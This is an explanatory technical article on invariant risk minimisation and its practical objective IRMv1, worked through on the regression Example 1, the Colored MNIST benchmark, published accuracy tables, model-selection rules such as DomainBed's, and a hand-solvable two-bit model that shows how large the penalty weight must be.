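# Invariant risk minimisation on Colored MNIST: why IRMv1 fails when spurious correlations outnumber training environments

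## What are invariant risk minimisation and IRMv1?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that the model relies only on patterns that hold in all of them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) because models often do well on data that resemble their training data but badly once conditions change. They stated IRM as an ideal optimisation problem, which is too hard to solve directly, and derived from it a practical training objective called IRMv1. Later papers often use the two names interchangeably, but *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) showed that the methods can behave very differently.

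The idea behind IRM comes from causal statistics. Invariant causal prediction (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016) searches for the subset of input variables whose relation to the target stays the same across experimental settings. The computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the search makes little sense for images, where the object may appear in different pixels each time. IRM learns a representation of the input instead of selecting variables. Its record is mixed, and Lopez-Paz, one of its four inventors, concedes in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that there was limited evidence that it worked better than ordinary training.

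### Cows, camels and environments

The usual illustration is a classifier for photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so a neural network can reach a low training error by labelling green pictures "cow" and beige pictures "camel". Such a network fails on a picture of a cow on a beach. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes with where people took the pictures. The animal's shape is an invariant feature because its relation to the label is the same everywhere.

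The two kinds of feature are hard to tell apart using a single pile of photographs. Suppose instead that there are two piles from two countries, and that 80% of the cows stand on grass in the first and 90% in the second. Each pile is an environment, meaning a labelled subset of the training data collected under one set of conditions. Grass goes with cows in both, but to a different degree, which suggests that grass is spurious. Shuffling the piles together removes this evidence. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this happened to MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The original data came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets would look alike.

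Ordinary training also pools the data. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the predictor f with the lowest average loss over all training examples. If Rₑ(f) stands for the expected loss, or risk, of f in environment e, and the environments are equally large, ERM minimises the sum of Rₑ(f) over the training environments. IRM aims at a low out-of-distribution error, which its inventors define as a worst case:

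R_OOD(f) = the largest Rₑ(f) over all possible environments e, including those absent from training.

In *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis that expands on the paper, Arjovsky (2019) notes that the definition has a weakness, because one inherently noisy environment can dominate the maximum and hide differences between predictors in the others. Arjovsky also writes that there is essentially no better method than ERM if future environments come from the same source as the training ones, only average performance matters, and nothing else is known about the data.

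In the cow example, shape predicts the label perfectly and grass does not, so ERM would learn to use shape if it had unlimited data. It fails because the data is limited and the network is very large. The problem is harder when the spurious feature predicts the label better than the invariant feature does in every training environment, because more data of the same kind then makes no difference. This is the case in Colored MNIST, the coloured-digit test on which Arjovsky and colleagues tried out IRM, and in a small regression problem that they call Example 1.

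### Example 1: a cause and an effect

Example 1 has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, and a target Y. X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y:

- X₁ is Gaussian noise with variance σ².
- Y equals X₁ plus fresh Gaussian noise with variance σ².
- X₂ equals Y plus Gaussian noise with variance 1.

There are two training environments, one with σ² = 10 and one with σ² = 20. A least-squares regression of Y on X₁ alone gives the coefficient 1 whatever σ² is. Regressing on X₂ alone gives σ²/(σ² + ½). With both inputs, X₁ gets 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ gets σ²/(σ² + 1). Putting in the numbers shows which coefficients move and how tempting the wrong ones are:

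| Inputs used | Coefficients at σ² = 10 | Coefficients at σ² = 20 | Mean squared error in the two environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ only | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the first row stays constant, and it has by far the largest error. ERM on the pooled data therefore learns a rule close to the last row, 0.0625·X₁ + 0.9375·X₂. This rule works as long as X₂ remains a close copy of Y. In a new environment where X₂ is fixed at a million, it predicts about 937,500 regardless of Y. Since X₂ can take any value in the full set of environments, Ŷ = X₁ is the only linear rule whose worst-case error is finite. It also describes how X₁ causes Y.

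Several established methods also fail to find this rule. One is minimising the worst loss among the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, the result is a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' losses. In Example 1, minimising any such average gives X₂ a coefficient between 0.909 and 0.952. Domain adaptation, a family of methods that look for features with the same distribution in every environment, would discard X₁ because its variance changes from 10 to 20. Invariant causal prediction compares the distributions of the regression errors, which change with the noise in Y. The expected value of Y at each value of X₁ does stay fixed.

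### The IRM problem

IRM splits the predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the input X into features Φ(X), and a classifier w turns those features into a prediction. (The name "classifier" applies even when the task is regression.) The problem is then:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: for every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk in e than w.

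This is a two-level problem because each constraint contains its own minimisation. Testing a candidate Φ requires finding the best classifier for it in each environment and checking whether a single w is best in all of them.

The constraint amounts to a condition on the data. For any value z of the representation, a classifier free to take any form can choose its output independently of its outputs for other values, so the best output is the one with the lowest average loss on the inputs with Φ(X) = z. Under squared loss, that is their mean label, E[Y | Φ(X) = z]. Under logistic loss, it is the log-odds of the label, which the mean label determines. One classifier can therefore be optimal in two environments exactly when the expected label given the representation is the same in both, at every value z that occurs in both. Huh and Baidya, in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, describe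 IRM in these terms, as conserving the expected label given the features.

In the cow example, suppose that the two animals are equally common and that camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass. If Φ keeps only the background, the probability of "cow" given green is 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. No single output for "green" is best in both, so this Φ violates the constraint. If Φ keeps only the shape, the probability of "cow" given the shape is the same in both countries.

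For classification with cross-entropy loss, Lopez-Paz states the condition as a conditional independence, meaning that once Φ(X) is known, knowing the environment does not help predict the label. The condition is weaker under squared loss, where only the label's mean given Φ(X) has to match across environments. X₁ therefore satisfies it in Example 1, even though the noise around its predictions doubles from one environment to the other.

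A representation that discards all features also satisfies the constraint in Example 1, because the mean of Y is zero in both environments and always predicting zero is then optimal in each. IRM chooses among the representations that satisfy the constraint by minimising the sum of risks. Predicting zero gives mean squared errors of 20 and 40 in the two environments, compared with 10 and 20 for X₁, so IRM selects X₁.

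### From IRM to IRMv1

Arjovsky and colleagues first replace the hard constraint with a penalty. They minimise

Σₑ [ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) + λ · D(w, Φ, e) ],

where D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e, and the weight λ sets the price of that shortfall. Everything then hangs on the choice of D, which has to be smooth enough for gradient descent.

For a linear classifier under squared loss, the best classifier in each environment has a closed formula, wₑ = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[ΦY], so D could be the squared distance between w and wₑ. In Example 1, however, gradient descent on this penalty would lead away from the solution. Let the representation be (X₁, c·X₂), where c scales the spurious input, and let w = (1, 0), which reads only the first entry. At c = 0 the representation is correct and the distance is zero. At c = 0.01 the representation has barely changed, but the best classifier compensates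 for the small c with a coefficient of about 91 when σ² = 10. The distance jumps from zero to thousands, then falls as c grows.

Avoiding the matrix inverse solves this problem. The optimal linear classifier satisfies the normal equations of least squares, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY], so D can be the squared norm of the difference between the two sides, which is zero exactly when w is optimal. In the same test, this penalty equals c²σ⁴, a smooth function of c with its minimum at c = 0.

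If training can change both Φ and w, it can drive the new penalty towards zero without learning any invariance. Multiplying Φ by a small number γ and dividing w by γ leaves the predictions unchanged but multiplies the penalty by γ². Fixing w at some non-zero value prevents this, and loses no generality because Φ can absorb any invertible change to w. The problem is then to find a representation on which that fixed classifier is optimal in every environment.

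More surprisingly, the fixed classifier can be a single number, 1.0. For linear predictors Arjovsky and colleagues prove the following. Let v be the vector of coefficients of the whole predictor. Then v splits into a representation and a classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if

vᵀ∇Rₑ(v) = 0 for every environment e.

The left-hand side is the rate at which the risk changes as we scale v. If w is optimal on top of Φ, no small change to w, including rescaling, lowers the risk. To prove the converse, we can use the output of v as a one-dimensional representation. The only linear classifiers on top of it are multiples of that output, and the condition implies that the best multiple is 1.0.

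Written for a general loss and a general network, this gives IRMv1:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ( dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1 )² ] over Φ.

Φ is now the entire model, from input to output. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, makes explicit that the number w is a dummy that training never changes. The gradient of the penalty passes through w and is used to update the parameters of Φ. The squared derivative, multiplied by λ, is the invariance penalty. In practice, one estimates the squared derivative by multiplying the derivatives from two separate random batches per environment, because squaring a single noisy estimate would give too large a value on average.

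### What λ does

With λ = 0, the penalty disappears and IRMv1 is ERM. As λ goes to infinity, the penalty becomes a hard constraint, and IRMv1 selects the predictor with the lowest training risk among those whose risk cannot be lowered by rescaling in any training environment. Kamath and colleagues stress that this limit is a scalar version of IRM and can differ from the full problem. Every predictor that meets IRM's constraint also passes the rescaling test, but so do some predictors that are not invariant. Arjovsky explains in his thesis that IRMv1 is limited to linear classifiers because with nonlinear ones the risk is in general not convex in w, so a zero derivative need not mean that w is optimal.

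Between the two extremes, λ must be large enough for the penalty to outweigh the reduction in training loss from using the spurious feature. In Example 1, with half the squared error as the loss, the invariant rule Ŷ = X₁ has a lower IRMv1 objective than the ERM rule only when λ exceeds about 82. Arjovsky and colleagues' published sample code for a version of this example weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the error.

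A closely related method, V-REx, penalises the variance of the risks themselves. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) defines its objective as Σₑ Rₑ(f) + β·Var(R₁(f), …, R_E(f)), where E is the number of training environments. Setting β = 0 gives ERM, and a very large β forces the risks to be equal.

### One number per environment

For a model with a single output, the derivative in the penalty is a single number. If the loss is half the squared error, this number is E[(Φ(X) − Y)·Φ(X)], the average of the model's error times its output. A positive value means the outputs in that environment are too large overall, so shrinking them would lower the loss, while a negative value means they are too small.

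In Example 1 one can follow these numbers by hand. The ERM rule gives +0.29 in the environment with σ² = 10 and −0.29 in the one with σ² = 20. The two cancel, as they must, because ERM has already found the best overall scale for the pooled data. The penalty squares each number before adding, so nothing cancels. For a general linear rule a·X₁ + b·X₂ the number is

σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b².

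The expression can be zero at both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if the bracket and b² are both zero. Then b = 0, and a is either 1, which gives the causal rule, or 0, which gives the rule that always predicts zero. Minimising the training loss selects the causal rule. With only one of the two environments, there would be a single equation for a and b. Its solutions form an ellipse that includes the least-squares rule for that environment, which relies mainly on X₂.

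Full invariance constrains the expected label at every value of the representation. IRMv1 replaces this constraint with one equation per environment, so E training environments give E equations, regardless of how many features the model could use.

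## How is Colored MNIST built, and what does a score on it show?

Colored MNIST is a two-class image task that Arjovsky and colleagues made from the MNIST digits to test IRMv1 on a neural network. It resembles Example 1, with the digit's shape as the cause X₁ and its colour as the effect X₂. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments, but its relation to the label is reversed in the test environment, so a network that relies on colour does far worse there than guessing.

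### The recipe

Each image goes through four steps:

1. The digit gets a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. With probability 0.25, that label flips. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
3. A colour code copies the final label, then flips with probability p, the flip rate of the environment.
4. The digit turns red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

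The flip rate is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the reversed test environment. Each training environment has 25,000 images, and the test environment has 10,000. The network receives each image as 14 × 14 pixels with a red and a green channel.

Since the flips in steps 2 and 3 are independent, the expected make-up of each environment follows by multiplication. "Shape is right" means here that the digit's group matches the final label, and likewise for colour:

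| Share of images where | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| shape and colour are both right | 67.5% | 60% | 7.5% |
| only colour is right | 22.5% | 20% | 2.5% |
| only shape is right | 7.5% | 15% | 67.5% |
| neither is right | 2.5% | 5% | 22.5% |

Shape is right 75% of the time in every column, while colour is right 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time at test. The second and third rows matter most, because there the two features point to different labels and a classifier has to follow one of them. In those rows, colour is right more often than shape in both training environments but almost always wrong at test.

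### Why the labels are noisy

Without the label noise in step 2, shape would predict the label perfectly. Using colour would then not reduce ERM's error, given enough data and a network able to read every digit. With 25% noise, shape predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time, less often than colour does in either training environment.

The noise has this effect only because colour copies the final label. If colour copied the preliminary label instead, with the same flip rates, it would agree with the final label 70% of the time in one training environment (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25) and 65% in the other. It would then be a noisy version of what the shape already shows and would add nothing to it. Because colour copies the final label, it gives evidence of whether that label was flipped, which the digit's shape cannot give. X₂ has the same advantage in Example 1, where it contains the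 noise in Y.

In *Fishr*, a paper on a rival method, Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022) left out the label noise (step 2) but kept the training settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had used for IRM. ERM scored 91.8% in the reversed test environment and IRM 82.2%, though part of the gap may come from settings tuned for the noisy task. With the noise put back in, the same network trained with ERM scored 14.0%, so ERM's failure on Colored MNIST depends heavily on the label noise.

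Kamath and colleagues made a smaller change to the label noise, cutting it to 10%, and set the colour flip rates to 0.2 and 0.25. Shape was then the stronger feature in both training environments. Networks trained with IRMv1 and with ERM had about the same loss in the reversed environment, whereas IRMv1's loss had been clearly lower with the original settings.

The two training flip rates must differ, because if they were equal, colour would look as invariant as shape. The test rate of 0.9 is far outside the training range, so even moderate reliance on colour lowers test accuracy by many points.

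### Reference scores

Random guessing gives 50% accuracy, as the two groups of digits are nearly the same size. Predicting from colour alone gives 85% on average in the training environments and 10% at test. A model that ignores colour and reads every digit correctly gets 75% in both training and test, because a quarter of the labels don't match the digit.

Models that ignore colour can score at most 75% at test, but models that use colour can score higher. A classifier built to exploit the reversed correlation could answer "0" for red and "1" for green and score 90%. A score above 75% would therefore be a sign that the model uses the reverse of the training correlation between colour and label.

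A real network misclassifies some digits. If it ignores colour and puts a share r of the digits in the right group, its expected accuracy is 0.75r + 0.25(1 − r), or 0.25 + 0.5r. Each percentage point lost on Colored MNIST then corresponds to two points lost in classifying digits. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network with ERM on grey images, so it could not use colour, and it scored 73.0% at test. By the formula, it put about 96% of the digits in the right group. A score of 73% is therefore a more realistic target for IRM than 75%.

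### The original results

Arjovsky and colleagues report the following accuracies, with means and standard deviations over ten runs:

| Model | Training environments | Reversed test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM (trained with IRMv1) | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Perfect shape-only model (hypothetical) | 75 | 75 |
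| Random guessing (hypothetical) | 50 | 50 |

When shape and colour disagree, colour is more likely to match the label in both training environments, so no rule based on these two features can average more than 85% training accuracy. ERM scores 2.4 points above this limit, and the excess must come from memorising the noisy labels of individual training images.

At test, ERM's accuracy is 7.1 points above the 10% that a rule using only colour would get. Shape and colour predict different labels on 70% of the test images, and switching from colour to shape on all of them would raise accuracy by 65 points. If the network recognises the digits correctly, the 7.1-point gain means that it follows shape on roughly one in nine of these images.

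IRM gives up almost 17 points in training and gains about 50 at test. It still uses colour a little, as its two scores show. For any fixed classifier, the expected accuracy at flip rate p is

(1 − p)·a + p·b,

where a is its accuracy on images whose colour agrees with the label and b its accuracy on the others. The average flip rate in training is 0.15 and the test rate is 0.9. Putting in 70.8% and 66.9% gives a ≈ 72% and b ≈ 66%. A model that ignored colour would have a = b, and its accuracy would be the same in every environment.

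Arjovsky and colleagues also checked for invariance more directly by plotting the probability of label 1 against the network's output, separately for each environment. For a perfectly invariant model, the curves would coincide. IRM's curves were closer together than ERM's but separated at extreme outputs. They suspect this is because few images produce such outputs and small differences there are hard to estimate.

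Ramé and colleagues reran the experiment and added a third measurement, the accuracy of the same trained networks when the test digits are grey. Their own method, Fishr, penalises differences between environments in the variance of the gradients of individual examples. The last row below shows the version that applies this penalty only to the layers that extract features:

| Model | Training environments | Reversed test environment | Grey test digits |
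|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4 ± 0.2 | 14.0 ± 0.7 | 71.0 ± 0.7 |
| IRM | 71.0 ± 0.5 | 65.6 ± 1.8 | 66.1 ± 0.2 |
| Fishr (feature layers) | 65.6 ± 1.3 | 73.8 ± 1.0 | 70.0 ± 0.9 |

The grey column shows that the ERM network had learned to recognise digits by shape. It misclassifies coloured digits because it gives colour more weight than shape. IRMv1 therefore has to change how the network weighs two features it can already detect. In this run, the IRM network was somewhat less accurate than the ERM network on grey digits.

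A test accuracy close to 75% is good evidence of invariance only if the training accuracy is about the same. In the last row, Fishr scores 73.8% in the test environment but 8 points lower in the training environments. By the formula above, it is right more often when colour disagrees with the label than when it agrees. It has learned, to some extent, to predict the opposite of what colour indicates, which raises its accuracy in the reversed environment.

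### Training settings

The network is small and fully connected, with three layers and a hidden width of 390. Ramé and colleagues list the other settings, which they copied from Arjovsky and colleagues' code. They use the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of about 0.0005 and a small penalty on large weights. They train for 501 epochs with batches of 25,000, so each update uses all the images of an environment and the network is updated only about 500 times.

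The weight λ of the invariance penalty stays low for the first 190 epochs and then jumps to about 91,257. Before the jump, the network trains much as it would under ERM and learns features that predict the label.

These numbers come from a random search over 50 combinations of settings. According to Kamath and colleagues, the search kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy over the training and test environments. This criterion favours a model that does equally well when colour reverses, which is what IRM is meant to achieve, and applying it requires labelled data from the reversed environment. Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for ERM arbitrarily, so the comparison between the two methods was uneven.

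Kamath and colleagues removed this advantage by looking at the whole range of outcomes. They trained 100 networks per method using squared loss, with settings drawn at random from the same search ranges. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM overall, so its improvement over ERM does not depend on one lucky combination of settings. But when they picked the IRMv1 network with the best training objective, with λ fixed at a million for the comparison, its test loss was notably worse than that of a model that always outputs zero. Selecting on the training data therefore missed the good IRMv1 networks among the 100.

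### Selecting a model without the test environment

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, made this problem central. Both had helped to invent IRM. They built DomainBed, a test suite that compares methods for learning from several environments and predicting in an unseen one, and they argued that such a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. They compared three rules:

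- **Training validation.** Set aside 20% of each training environment and choose the model with the best accuracy on these images.
- **Leave one environment out.** Train with one training environment missing, measure accuracy on it, and repeat for each of the others. Choose the settings with the best average, then retrain on all the training environments.
- **Test validation.** Choose the model with the best accuracy on images set aside from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark.

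Their Colored MNIST uses all 70,000 MNIST digits at the full 28 × 28 pixels and a convolutional network. Each method gets 20 random combinations of settings, and the whole procedure runs three times. The accuracies in the reversed environment, with standard errors, were:

| Rule for choosing settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training validation | 10.0 ± 0.0 | 10.1 ± 0.2 |
| Leave one environment out | 10.0 ± 0.1 | 10.0 ± 0.2 |
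| Test validation (oracle) | 30.0 ± 0.3 | 65.2 ± 0.8 |

Under both model-selection rules that don't use the test environment, IRM does no better than a classifier that uses only colour. Training validation fails because the held-out images have the same flip rates as the training images, so a colour classifier scores 85% on them and a shape classifier at most 75%.

Leaving one environment out has the same flaw here. A colour rule learned in either training environment also works in the other, scoring 90% where the flip rate is 0.1 and 80% where it is 0.2, so it again averages 85%. Each trial run also trains on only one environment, so IRM has nothing to compare.

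The selection rule can also fail in the opposite way. DomainBed uses each of the three environments in turn as the test environment. When the test flip rate is 0.1, the training flip rates are 0.2 and 0.9, and a colour rule learned in one training environment fails in the other. Colour rules average 15% accuracy in the environment they weren't trained on, so the selection rule ranks them well below a network that has learned nothing and scores 50%. The models chosen this way scored 46.0% (ERM) and 49.3% (IRM), both close to guessing, probably because the selection rule favoured settings under which the networks barely learned.

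With training validation, ERM scores 72.7% in that configuration. Pooling flip rates of 0.2 and 0.9 makes colour wrong 55% of the time, so colour is nearly useless and ERM learns the shape. The same happens when the test rate is 0.2 and the training rates are 0.1 and 0.9. DomainBed's headline score for Colored MNIST averages the three configurations, which gives 52.0% for ERM and 51.8% for IRM under training validation. These averages are close to chance because they combine two near-successes with one almost complete failure. Only the configuration that tests on the reversed environment resembles the original experiment.

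In the oracle row, ERM had the same access to the test environment and the same number of attempts as IRM, but still finished 35 points behind. IRMv1 can therefore discard colour under settings that a modest search will find, if labelled test data is available to identify them. The original 66.9% supports that claim, but it does not show that someone with only the two training environments would have ended up with the same model.

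There is no agreed solution. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention a suggestion from the paper that introduced V-REx, to tune the settings on a different dataset, and note that this depends on how closely the two datasets are related. Robey (2024) still includes Colored MNIST among the tests in the doctoral thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, and selects models by holding out one environment at a time. Scores from papers that use different selection rules are not comparable, even if the dataset is identical.

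### What a good score establishes

Colored MNIST is useful because we know which feature is invariant and how misleading the other one is. If a method fails here under favourable settings, the cause is easier to find than in a set of photographs. A success is harder to generalise from, because the dataset is simple in several ways that help the method.

The label noise is 25% in every environment, so a shape-only model has the same expected loss in each, which is the property V-REx trains for. In Example 1, by contrast, the invariant rule's error differs between environments, and strictly requiring equal losses would rule it out. Colored MNIST cannot distinguish a method that finds invariant features from one that equalises losses.

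The mix of digits and the mix of labels also stay constant across environments. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that conditional domain adaptation, which looks for features with the same distribution within each class in every environment, could in principle solve the task as well as IRM. Conditional domain adaptation would fail if the mix of digits changed. In practice, the version in DomainBed reached only 40.5% accuracy in the reversed environment, even with test validation.

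In Colored MNIST, colour and digit shape are independent given the label. In real photographs, the background and the visible shape usually vary together, even among images with the same label. For example, a camel in a desert may be smaller in the picture, or in a different pose, than a camel in a zoo. Every training image in Colored MNIST also comes with a record of its environment, whereas someone with one unsorted collection of photographs would first have to find a useful way to divide it into environments.

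Results on other datasets give little reason to expect success on Colored MNIST to carry over. With test validation, IRM beat ERM by 70.2% to 58.5% on DomainBed's three-way average for Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, five of them collections of natural images or drawings, IRM averaged about 69.0% against ERM's 70.7%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in those datasets the environment changes what the images look like but probably not how an image relates to its label, whereas in Colored MNIST that relation changes. Ramé and colleagues, whose method does well on it, call Colored MNIST a proof of concept.

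Colored MNIST has one spurious feature with two values, and two training environments. A good score therefore does not show how IRMv1 behaves when there are as many spurious features as environments, which is why later versions add a coloured patch or more classes.

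## How does IRMv1 discard colour when it has two environments?

Colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, so no single level of confidence in colour suits both. The invariance penalty measures this mismatch. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both environments, so a rule based on shape can have zero penalty. A model small enough to solve by hand shows how IRMv1 discards colour and how large the penalty weight λ must be for this to happen.

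### The two-bit model

Kamath and colleagues replace each Colored MNIST image with two bits, one for shape and one for colour. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each bit copies the label but flips with a fixed probability, which is 0.25 for shape and the environment's flip rate p for colour. This model keeps the correlations of Colored MNIST but removes the need to recognise digits.

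There are only four possible inputs, so a predictor is a list of four numbers. Under squared loss, ERM outputs the average label for each input in the pooled data, where the flip rate for colour averages 0.15. IRM outputs the average label given the shape alone:

| Shape bit | Colour bit | ERM output | IRM output |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.889 | 0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.308 | 0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.308 | −0.5 |
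| −1 | −1 | −0.889 | −0.5 |

In the second row, the shape and colour bits differ. The label is +1 if shape matches it and colour does not (probability 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125), and −1 if colour matches it and shape does not (probability 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125). The average label in this row is (0.1125 − 0.2125)/0.325 = −0.308, so ERM's output has the same sign as the colour bit.

With half the squared error as the loss, ERM's average training loss is about 0.22 and IRM's is 0.375. In the reversed environment, ERM's loss rises to 0.985, while IRM's stays at 0.375. ERM does much worse there than a predictor that ignores its input and always outputs zero, which has a loss of 0.5.

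IRM discards colour because the average label given a colour bit of +1 differs between the training environments, at 0.8 in one and 0.6 in the other. Using both bits doesn't help, since the average label when both are +1 is 0.93 in one environment and 0.85 in the other. IRM keeps shape because the average label given a shape bit of +1 is 0.5 in both. IRMv1 with an infinite λ also selects the shape rule in this example, although Kamath and colleagues found other settings in which it does not.

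### The penalty by hand

The penalty is easier to interpret with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The model's output is then the log-odds of the label. A rule that uses only colour and fits the average flip rate of 0.15 outputs ±ln(0.85/0.15) = ±1.73, while a rule that uses only shape outputs ±ln(0.75/0.25) = ±1.10.

Take any rule with outputs ±c. An output of this size implies a certain accuracy s, which is 0.85 for the colour rule and 0.75 for the shape rule. Suppose the rule is actually right in a fraction r of cases. If we multiply its output by w, the derivative of the loss at w = 1 is −c(1 − s) for each correct prediction and +cs for each wrong one. The average is

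−c(1 − s)·r + cs·(1 − r) = c·(s − r).

The derivative is therefore the size of the output times the difference between implied and actual accuracy. For the colour rule, it is 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.90) = −0.087 in the environment with p = 0.1 and 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80) = +0.087 in the other. For the shape rule, it is 1.10 × (0.75 − 0.75) = 0 in both.

The last row below shows the ERM rule, which uses both features. Its output is the sum of the other two outputs because shape and colour are independent given the label.

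| Rule | Derivative at p = 0.1 | Derivative at p = 0.2 | Mean squared derivative | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.562 |
| Colour only | −0.087 | +0.087 | 0.0075 | 0.423 |
| Both (ERM) | −0.058 | +0.058 | 0.0033 | 0.354 |

The colour rule's loss is 0.140 lower than the shape rule's. The colour rule's penalty outweighs this advantage when λ exceeds 0.140/0.0075, or about 19, and the shape rule then has the lower IRMv1 objective. (IRMv1 sums over environments instead of averaging, but this doubles both terms and leaves the threshold unchanged.) The ERM rule has a lower loss and a smaller penalty than the colour rule, so the shape rule has a lower objective than the ERM rule only when λ exceeds about 62.

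The signs of the derivatives show that the colour rule is too cautious where colour is right 90% of the time and too confident where it is right 80% of the time. A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) proves that a binary classifier calibrated in every training environment is also invariant across them. Calibration alone doesn't make a classifier useful, because one that always outputs the overall frequency of the label is calibrated.

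### Why λ starts low and ends high

Raising λ past the threshold of 62 doesn't remove colour completely. Starting from the shape rule, adding a small weight b on colour lowers the loss by about 0.26b. If the weight on shape adjusts to compensate, the mean squared derivative rises by only about 0.00074b², which IRMv1 multiplies by λ. When b is small enough, the drop in loss exceeds the added penalty, so the best rule uses a little colour at any finite λ. The best b is roughly 0.26/(2 × 0.00074 × λ), or about 0.02 when λ is 10,000, compared with a weight of 1.10 on shape.

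At the λ of about 91,257 that Arjovsky and colleagues used, b would be about 0.002, which is too small to affect accuracy. The slight reliance on colour in their trained network must have another cause, such as limited data or incomplete optimisation.

A large λ causes a different problem at the start of training, because a model that always outputs zero also has zero penalty. A shape rule with outputs ±0.5 has a derivative of about −0.064, which gives a penalty of about 41 when λ is 10,000. Moving from zero to the full shape rule lowers the loss by only 0.13, so gradient descent that starts near zero with a large λ is likely to stay there.

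*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) derives the penalty for a small model whose output depends on the product of two weights. When the weights are near zero, the penalty grows with the fourth power of their size, whereas the loss changes with the second power. The penalty is negligible at the beginning, but a large λ makes it dominate while the weights are still small. The early period of low λ gets the network past this stage.

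### How different must the environments be?

In each environment, the colour rule's derivative is proportional to the difference between that environment's flip rate and the average. Halving the gap between the two flip rates halves the derivatives and quarters the penalty, so λ must be four times as large to have the same effect. If the gap is zero, the ERM rule has no penalty at any λ.

*Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) reports results on a version of Colored MNIST with one training environment, where the flip rate is 0.05, and a test environment where it is 0.95. IRM scored 5.0% at test, the same as a rule that uses only colour would. Choosing the settings on labelled test data made no difference.

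Kamath and colleagues prove that, in the two-bit model, any two distinct flip rates are enough to identify the predictors that pass IRMv1's test in all such environments. Neural networks need a larger difference between the rates. *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Choe, Ham and Park, 2020) repeats the Colored MNIST experiment with the two flip rates set equally far above and below 0.2, varying the gap between them. A larger gap strengthens the signal available to the penalty but leaves ERM's problem unchanged, because the pooled data keep the same average flip rate.

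IRMv1 beat ERM in the reversed environment whenever there was a gap, and it passed 50% accuracy at a gap of about 0.05. Its accuracy kept rising as the gap widened and approached 70.6%, the accuracy of the same network trained on grey images.

The hand calculation is more optimistic. With an average flip rate of 0.2 and a gap of 0.05, the shape rule beats the ERM rule once λ exceeds about 310. Choe and colleagues used 10,000, so shape should have won easily. But the calculation assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, whereas their networks were trained on 25,000 images per environment for 500 updates. A low penalty on the training data also does not guarantee good test accuracy, as *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) found when it compared methods that reduced the penalty about equally well on Colored MNIST.

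IRMv1 can help even when colour is a weaker guide to the label than shape. Choe and colleagues tested this with flip rates of 0.35 and 0.45. In the reversed environment, ERM scored 61.6% and IRMv1 scored 71.6%, the same as the grey-image network. When they instead removed the label noise and kept the original flip rates, ERM did slightly better than IRMv1 (92.7% against 91.0%), even though they trained IRMv1 for 20 times as many steps as usual.

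The mechanism also works on text. Choe and colleagues took sentences labelled positive or negative from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and added a final punctuation mark as the "colour", with a full stop for positive and an exclamation mark for negative. With the flip rates and label noise of Colored MNIST, ERM scored 30.4% on sentences with the reversed correlation. IRMv1 scored 61.4%, almost the same as the 61.5% the model scored when trained with ERM on sentences without the added punctuation. Choe and colleagues used accuracy on the reversed sentences when searching for settings, so the result has the same weakness as the original one.

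### What if shape varies too?

IRMv1 also needs the relation between shape and label to stay the same, or at least to vary less than the relation between colour and label. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* states both requirements and builds its training environments to meet them. Real data may not meet them. For example, people in one country might label photographs less carefully than people in another, and the penalty would then count against the invariant feature as well.

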